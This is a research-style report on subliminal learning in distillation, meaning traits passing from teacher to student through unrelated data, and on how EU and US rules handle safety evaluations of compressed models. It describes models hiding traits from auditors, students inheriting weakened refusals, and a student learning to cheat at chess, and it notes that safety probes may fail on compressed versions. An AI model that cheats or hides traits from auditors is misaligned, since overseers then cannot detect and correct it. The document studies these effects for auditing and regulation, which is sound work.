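W = W₀ + (α/r) BA

B and A are narrow matrices. The rank, r, limits how complex the correction can be, and α sets the correction's size. In Nief and colleagues' experiments with Qwen2.5-7B, transfer was strongest at a middle rank, which was 8 for cats and 64 for eagles, owls and wolves. Transfer disappeared when the researchers trained all the weights, so they call the effect an artifact of LoRA.

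Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, also found subliminal learning only with LoRA. They traced the animal preference to a single direction in the teacher's activations. Removing that direction while the teacher wrote the numbers almost eliminated the transfer. The students learned a similar direction, and undoing their change along it removed more than half of the preference they had acquired. The authors propose that such a direction affects which animal and which numbers a model chooses, but that its effect on numbers is specific to the model. This would explain why the preference rarely passes between different models.

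*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) provides a counterexample to the LoRA claim. Training all the weights of Pythia-160M produced transfer, even with plain gradient descent, which had not produced it in the experiments by Blank and colleagues. The paper cites a 2026 post by Lawrence Feng, which argues that subliminal learning happens at every LoRA rank if the learning rate is right and there is enough data. Pythia-160M is much smaller than the chat models in the other two studies, so full fine-tuning may still suppress the effect in many practical settings.

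Tang and colleagues also tested whether the teacher and student need the same starting weights. They used many different training settings to train students on numbers generated by teachers that preferred a certain animal. They counted the runs in which the student gave that animal a higher probability than any control student did.

| Teacher and student | Runs above every control | Median gain in those runs |
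|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different sizes of Pythia | 18% | 1.9 points |
| Pythia and OLMo, two model families | 14% | 2.5 points |

Transfer was statistically significant in every row, so it does not require shared starting weights. This is consistent with the theorem, which gives only a sufficient condition. But transfer was far stronger when the teacher and student shared the whole model. The strongest results between different Pythia models often came after long training that also damaged the student's language ability. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) likewise reports substantially weaker transfer between models than within one.

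Brockers and colleagues reached a related conclusion with small networks that recognise handwritten digits. A student learned to recognise digits by matching extra, unrelated outputs of its teacher on random noise. This still worked when the student's hidden layers had different starting weights from the teacher's, provided there were enough extra outputs. When the researchers randomised the student's output layer for digits, accuracy fell to chance.

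Tang and colleagues found transfer in 26 of 30 pairs of different models when students learned from the teacher's probabilities instead of its numbers. The students trained on their own text, from which the researchers had removed references to the animal, but the teacher's probabilities still covered animal names. In a version of the experiment that used only the teacher's most likely tokens, leaving those names out of the loss sharply reduced the transfer, and almost none remained between Pythia-160M and the larger Pythia-410M. Much of the signal was therefore in the probabilities for animal names rather than in unrelated outputs, although a developer who checked only the text would have missed it.

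The system prompt, the standing instruction at the start of a conversation, can also hide a trait from an auditor. Nief and colleagues trained a Qwen student on numbers generated by a teacher model that favoured wolves, using a system prompt that called the student ChatGPT. The student mentioned wolves in 97.9% of its answers about favourite animals when tested with the same prompt, but in only 0.9% with Qwen's default prompt. Nief and colleagues take this as a sign that the effect is fragile. It also gives auditors a reason to test the student with the system prompts from its training as well as the ones users will see.

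### How much of a teacher's behaviour transfers

König, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, measured transfer for a trait that matters more to safety. They weakened the refusals of two chat models to different degrees and trained copies of the original models on the weakened models' answers to harmless prompts. Control students learned from the unmodified teachers' answers to the same prompts. The transfer ratio is

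ratio = ( student's harmful compliance − control student's ) / ( weakened teacher's − normal teacher's )

A ratio of 0 means that none of the teacher's change reached the student, and 1 means that all of it did.

| Model | Weakened teacher's harmful compliance | Student's harmful compliance | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 45% | 5% | 0.07 |
| Llama-2-7B | 94% | 25% | 0.25 |
| Llama-2-7B | 97% | 33% | 0.32 |
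| Qwen2.5-7B | 23% | 12% | 0.32 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 59% | 25% | 0.35 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 83% | 41% | 0.44 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92% | 60% | 0.61 |

The control students complied with only 2% and 6% of the harmful requests, so training on harmless answers does not explain the rise. The Llama-2 student picked up little of its teacher's compliance until the teacher was severely compromised, while the Qwen2.5 student picked up a large share at every level of compromise. The test had only 100 prompts, so the figures are rough, and the 95% interval for the Llama student at 25% ran from 17.5% to 34.3%. The training data were ordinary written answers, which may have carried visible signs of the teacher's condition, such as a more compliant tone. This makes the experiment a less clear test of hidden signals, but closer to how developers distil models in practice.

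More complex traits can transfer too. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a teacher to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a female name. A student trained only on number sequences and the teacher's probabilities for them answered in French on 23.5% of prompts with female names and on none with male names. In another experiment, a teacher that cheated at computer chess passed on the habit through number sequences. Its students tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model and at most 7.3% for students of control teachers.

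Dubiński and colleagues also found that transfer can depend on how much of the teacher's output is used to train the student. They trained a teacher to predict the outputs of a small random neural network, then trained students on unrelated text the teacher generated. A student trained on the teacher's 32 most likely tokens at each position explained 38% of the variance in the network's outputs, compared with 92% for the teacher. A student trained only on the sampled text explained none, although it learned the right answer format. The French trigger and chess experiments both used teachers and students from the same base model, so they do not show that such traits pass to a different, smaller model.

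A student may also acquire a neighbouring trait more strongly than the teacher's own. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (Zhao and Zhong, 2026) compared 30 candidate traits at a time, such as colours or cities. In 75.3% of cases, some other trait gained more log-probability than the teacher's. If the gains had been random, this would have happened in about 97% of cases, so the teacher's trait did have an advantage. But a teacher that preferred emerald could make its student favour green, and an auditor who tested only for emerald could then underestimate the change.

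### Testing for lost safeguards and new traits

Choosing the training outputs does not give a developer full control over what the student gains or loses. Training on harmless instructions weakened refusals, training on refusals in many languages led to more unsafe answers, and training on number sequences passed on a trigger that appeared nowhere in the data. Inspecting the distillation data therefore cannot replace testing the student.

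Tests for lost safeguards should compare the student with both the teacher and the student before distillation, using the chat template and system prompts that users will encounter. If the developer or its customers plan to fine-tune the student, the auditor should repeat the tests after a harmless round of fine-tuning, because such a round exposed the weakness of Shang and colleagues' off-policy student.

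An auditor testing for new traits should start from what they know about the teacher and also test related behaviour. A control student trained on the same prompts, but with answers from a version of the teacher without the suspected trait, would show whether the trait came from the teacher or from fine-tuning in general. Often no such version exists, or the auditor does not know which trait to suspect. Broad behavioural tests can still find changes that appear often, but they could easily miss a trait like the French answers, which appeared only when a prompt contained a female name.

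## How rules and developers treat evaluations of a parent model

A developer that compresses a model has to decide which of the parent's tests to repeat. European and American rules now affect that decision, but none requires evidence that the compressed model and its parent share internal mechanisms. They mostly depend on comparisons of training compute or benchmark scores, or on who did the compression.

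### "Similarly safe or safer" models in Europe

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations has this risk. Developers can sign the voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) to help show that they meet these duties. The code sets out when a signatory may do less for a model because it is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model.

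The developer must know the reference model well, which the Code assumes for the developer's own models. The reference model must also have passed the Code's full risk assessment, with a report to the EU's AI Office. A model that was on the market before the Code's publication in July 2025 can serve as a reference without that assessment, provided there are no reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable.

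The developer then compares the two models separately for each risk, such as help with biological weapons. The new model qualifies if it meets three conditions:

1. The developer foresees no materially different way for it to cause the harm.
2. Its scores on relevant lightweight benchmarks are all no higher than the reference model's, ignoring negligible errors and minor gains that do not materially raise the risk.
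3. The developer knows of no difference in architecture, capabilities, propensities, affordances or safety mitigations that could be expected to raise the risk materially, and has no other reason to think the risk is higher.

Propensities are a model's tendencies, such as a tendency to deceive. Affordances include its access to tools and the way the developer releases it.

The Code has no special rule for distilled or quantized versions, but many would be natural candidates for its exemptions, since they often score slightly below a parent that the same developer has already assessed. If a version qualifies, the developer does not have to obtain independent external evaluations, give outside researchers free access to the version after release, or publish a summary of its report on the model. It must still assess the risks itself and justify the comparison to the AI Office, but it need not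 repeat earlier work that is "still appropriate". If the reference model later loses its status, the developer has six months to find another or do the work it skipped.

The third condition can cover hidden motives and broken monitors, but it depends on what the developer knows. A developer that has never examined the student's activations knows of no differences there. The benchmarks are unlikely to reveal any, just as class accuracy did not reveal the lost attribute in Nielsen and colleagues' bird experiment.

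Other parts of the Code, by Samwald and colleagues, do provide for internal evidence by requiring developers to give evaluation teams access to activations, gradients and logits where appropriate. Developers must also test whether their safety mitigations work, including under attack, even for a model with "similarly safe" status. A probe used as a monitor is a mitigation, so there is a good case that the developer has to test it on the compressed version. A developer could reply that the test on the parent model is still appropriate, and the Code does not specify when that is true for a probe.

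### When a compressed model counts as new

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give distillation and quantization as examples of techniques that make it hard to tell where one model ends and another begins. The Commission therefore treats everything a provider does to a model after its large pre-training run as part of the same model's lifecycle. This clearly covers the provider's own quantized versions. It is less clear whether it covers a distilled student that starts from random weights, because the guidelines also allow for the parent and student to be different models.

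A compressed version that counts as the same model is still subject to assessment, because the provider's duties last for the model's whole lifecycle. Under the Code, a developer must update its report if the model's capabilities or propensities change materially. If a deliberate change to the model is the cause, the developer must complete the assessment before releasing the changed version. In practice, reassessment therefore depends on whether the developer regards compression as a material change.

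The guidelines also determine how much of the parent's compute counts towards the 10²⁵ threshold. The compute used to train inherited weights and to generate private synthetic data counts, but the compute used to train a distillation teacher does not. For a standard transformer, training compute is roughly 6 × parameters × training tokens, and generating text takes about a third as much compute per token as training on it. A teacher with 400 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens would therefore take about 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations to train. The table gives approximate counts for three possible students of this teacher.

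| Student | Its own training | Counted from the teacher | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher pruned to 200 billion parameters, then distilled on 0.1 trillion tokens | 1.2 × 10²³ | 3.6 × 10²⁵ | 3.6 × 10²⁵ |
| 8 billion parameters, random start, 1 trillion tokens of private teacher text | 4.8 × 10²² | 8 × 10²³ | 8.5 × 10²³ |
| The same, but the teacher's text is public | 4.8 × 10²² | 0 | 4.8 × 10²² |

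Only the pruned student exceeds the threshold above which a model is presumed to pose systemic risk. The two students with random starting weights would fall below it if considered as separate models, although findings about the parent's internals are least likely to hold for them. The Commission can still designate a smaller model as posing systemic risk if its capabilities or impact justify it.

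Different rules apply when another company compresses the model. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, that company becomes a provider only if its modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute, and even then it has to document only the modification. Freshfields, a law firm, explains that this test is a proxy for a significant change in generality, capabilities or systemic risk. If the original compute is unknown and the company cannot estimate it, the cutoff for a systemic-risk model is a third of 10²⁵ operations. The test does not apply to the original provider, according to Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025).

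The amount of compute used to modify a model is a poor guide to whether its safeguards survive. Magnitude pruning needs no training, yet it badly weakened Llama-2's refusals in Chhabra and Khalili's experiments. A company that pruned someone else's model this way would use none of its compute allowance. The Commission's guidelines are not binding, but the Commission bases enforcement on them and has been able to fine providers since August 2026.

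### New York and California

The original version of New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, covered models distilled from a frontier model if the compute cost more than $5 million, according to a client alert on JD Supra. In March 2026, lawmakers removed that clause and a requirement for annual independent audits, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026).

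The amended version of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect in January 2027. It defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including any later fine-tuning or other material modification. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) has used the same definition since January 2026. A pruned version of a frontier model would probably count, because the developer has modified an existing foundation model. A small student model trained from random weights probably would not, because neither law adds the teacher's training compute to the student's.

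California's lawmakers knew this approach left a gap. They warned in their findings that models "behind the frontier" may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and that new legislation may then be needed. They also wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies.

For models that do count, both states require a new transparency report before or at the release of a "substantially modified version". Large developers, with annual revenue above $500 million, must explain in their own safety frameworks how they decide when a modification is substantial. One developer could count every distilled version as substantially modified, while another excludes quantization and light pruning. But a large developer that breaks its own framework risks a fine of up to $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations in New York.

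A system card can serve as the transparency report. Large developers must summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and the role of outside evaluators, but neither state lists the model version used in each test among the required contents. The EU's rules are stricter and require the developer's report to compare evaluation scores across versions. However, that report goes to the AI Office, and the public may never see even a summary if the model is "similarly safe".

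Readers therefore depend on developers to disclose when a result comes from a different version of the model, as Anthropic did in its Claude Mythos 5.1 system card for activations taken from an early snapshot.

### What the rules compare

| Rule | Basis for comparison | A change it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code, "similarly safe" models | Risk scenarios, benchmark scores and known differences | A lost or new feature that nobody looked for |
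| EU guidelines, same provider | Who developed the model after pre-training | A change in behaviour that the provider wrongly considers immaterial |
| EU guidelines, other developers | Compute used for the modification | Pruning that weakens refusals |
| New York and California | Total compute, and the developer's own definition of a substantial modification | Unsafe behaviour in a small student with random starting weights |

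None of these rules requires a student to agree with its parent on ordinary inputs, which is the weakest of the four levels of sharing in the opening section. The EU Code's benchmark condition tests only whether the student is more capable than its parent, so a student that scores far below its parent on everything would pass. Even equal benchmark scores would not establish that the two models agree on ordinary inputs.

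### The argument from lower capability

For dangerous capabilities, a one-sided test can be enough. Suppose a parent model, tested as hard as a determined attacker would test it, falls short of the level at which it could help a novice make a weapon. If the student is no more capable at the relevant tasks, it falls short too:

student's capability ≤ parent's capability < danger threshold

This argument works even if the two models have nothing in common internally, because the claim is only about the most each can do. It still depends on three assumptions.

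**The tests must cover the dangerous task.** Students are not always weaker than their teachers, as Minitron's result on number sequences showed. A student distilled mainly on chemistry could outperform its teacher in chemistry while scoring lower than it on general benchmarks.

The student's low scores must reflect a lack of ability. A student may also score badly because it refuses or because the test uses an unfamiliar prompt format, and someone could then fine-tune the student to recover the ability. Samwald and colleagues require developers to match the efforts of realistic attackers in full evaluations, but a lightweight benchmark may not meet that standard.

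Applying a parent model's safety evaluation to its compressed student requires that the parent be safe because it lacks the ability to do harm. The argument fails if the parent is above the capability threshold and depends on safeguards. Suppose the parent complies with 3% of harmful requests and gives useful help in 40% of those cases, while the student complies with 20% and gives useful help in 30% of those cases. The parent then gives useful help on 1.2% of harmful requests, and the student on 6%.

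| | Complies | Useful when it complies | Harmful requests that get useful help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent | 3% | 40% | 1.2% |
| Student | 20% | 30% | 6.0% |

The student is less capable but gives useful help five times as often. A student is also cheaper to run, and if its developer publishes the weights, users can remove its remaining safeguards. Under the EU Code, a model's release strategy and how easily its safeguards can be removed are both sources of risk, so a developer should consider them under the third condition.

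Lower capability gives even less support to claims about refusals. Recognising a mildly worded harmful request takes some skill, so a weaker model may refuse less reliably. In the distillation experiments in the previous section, some students also lost refusals they already had. Whether a monitor still works depends on how the student's activations relate to the probe and its threshold, which an auditor cannot infer from a lower chemistry score.

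Claims about motives carry over less reliably from parent to student. If a safety case rests on the parent being unable to carry out a hidden plan without detection, a less capable student under equally good monitoring should also be unable to. But if the case rests on the parent having no hidden goal, the student's lower capability is irrelevant. In work by Dubiński and colleagues, student models learned to cheat at chess from number sequences, and a comparison of general ability would not have revealed this.

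### The case against repeating every audit

Developers have good reasons not to repeat every evaluation on each version of a model. Samwald and colleagues suggest allowing at least 20 business days for most evaluations of systemic risk. A model released in four sizes, each at three levels of precision, has 12 versions. At that minimum, evaluating them one after another for a single risk would take 240 business days, or about a working year. Teams can work in parallel and reuse tests, but they would still need far more staff and compute than for one version.

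Qualified outside evaluators may also be hard to find. The European Commission acknowledges that the evaluation ecosystem is still developing and that its methods may be inconsistent at first. A full review of every update could delay safety fixes, leaving users with the more dangerous version for longer. If a quantized model behaves almost exactly like the original, repeating a month of expert testing may reveal little.

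These arguments are strongest for expensive capability tests, which are sometimes unnecessary for a less capable model. They are much weaker for tests of safeguards, because a developer with a set of labelled requests can measure a student's refusals and a probe's error rates automatically, without a new team of specialists.

The EU Code requires signatories to run lighter evaluations, which can be automated, at trigger points that they choose and justify in their safety frameworks. A developer could make every pruning, quantization or distillation step a trigger point, and reserve the full assessment for versions whose results differ from the parent's.
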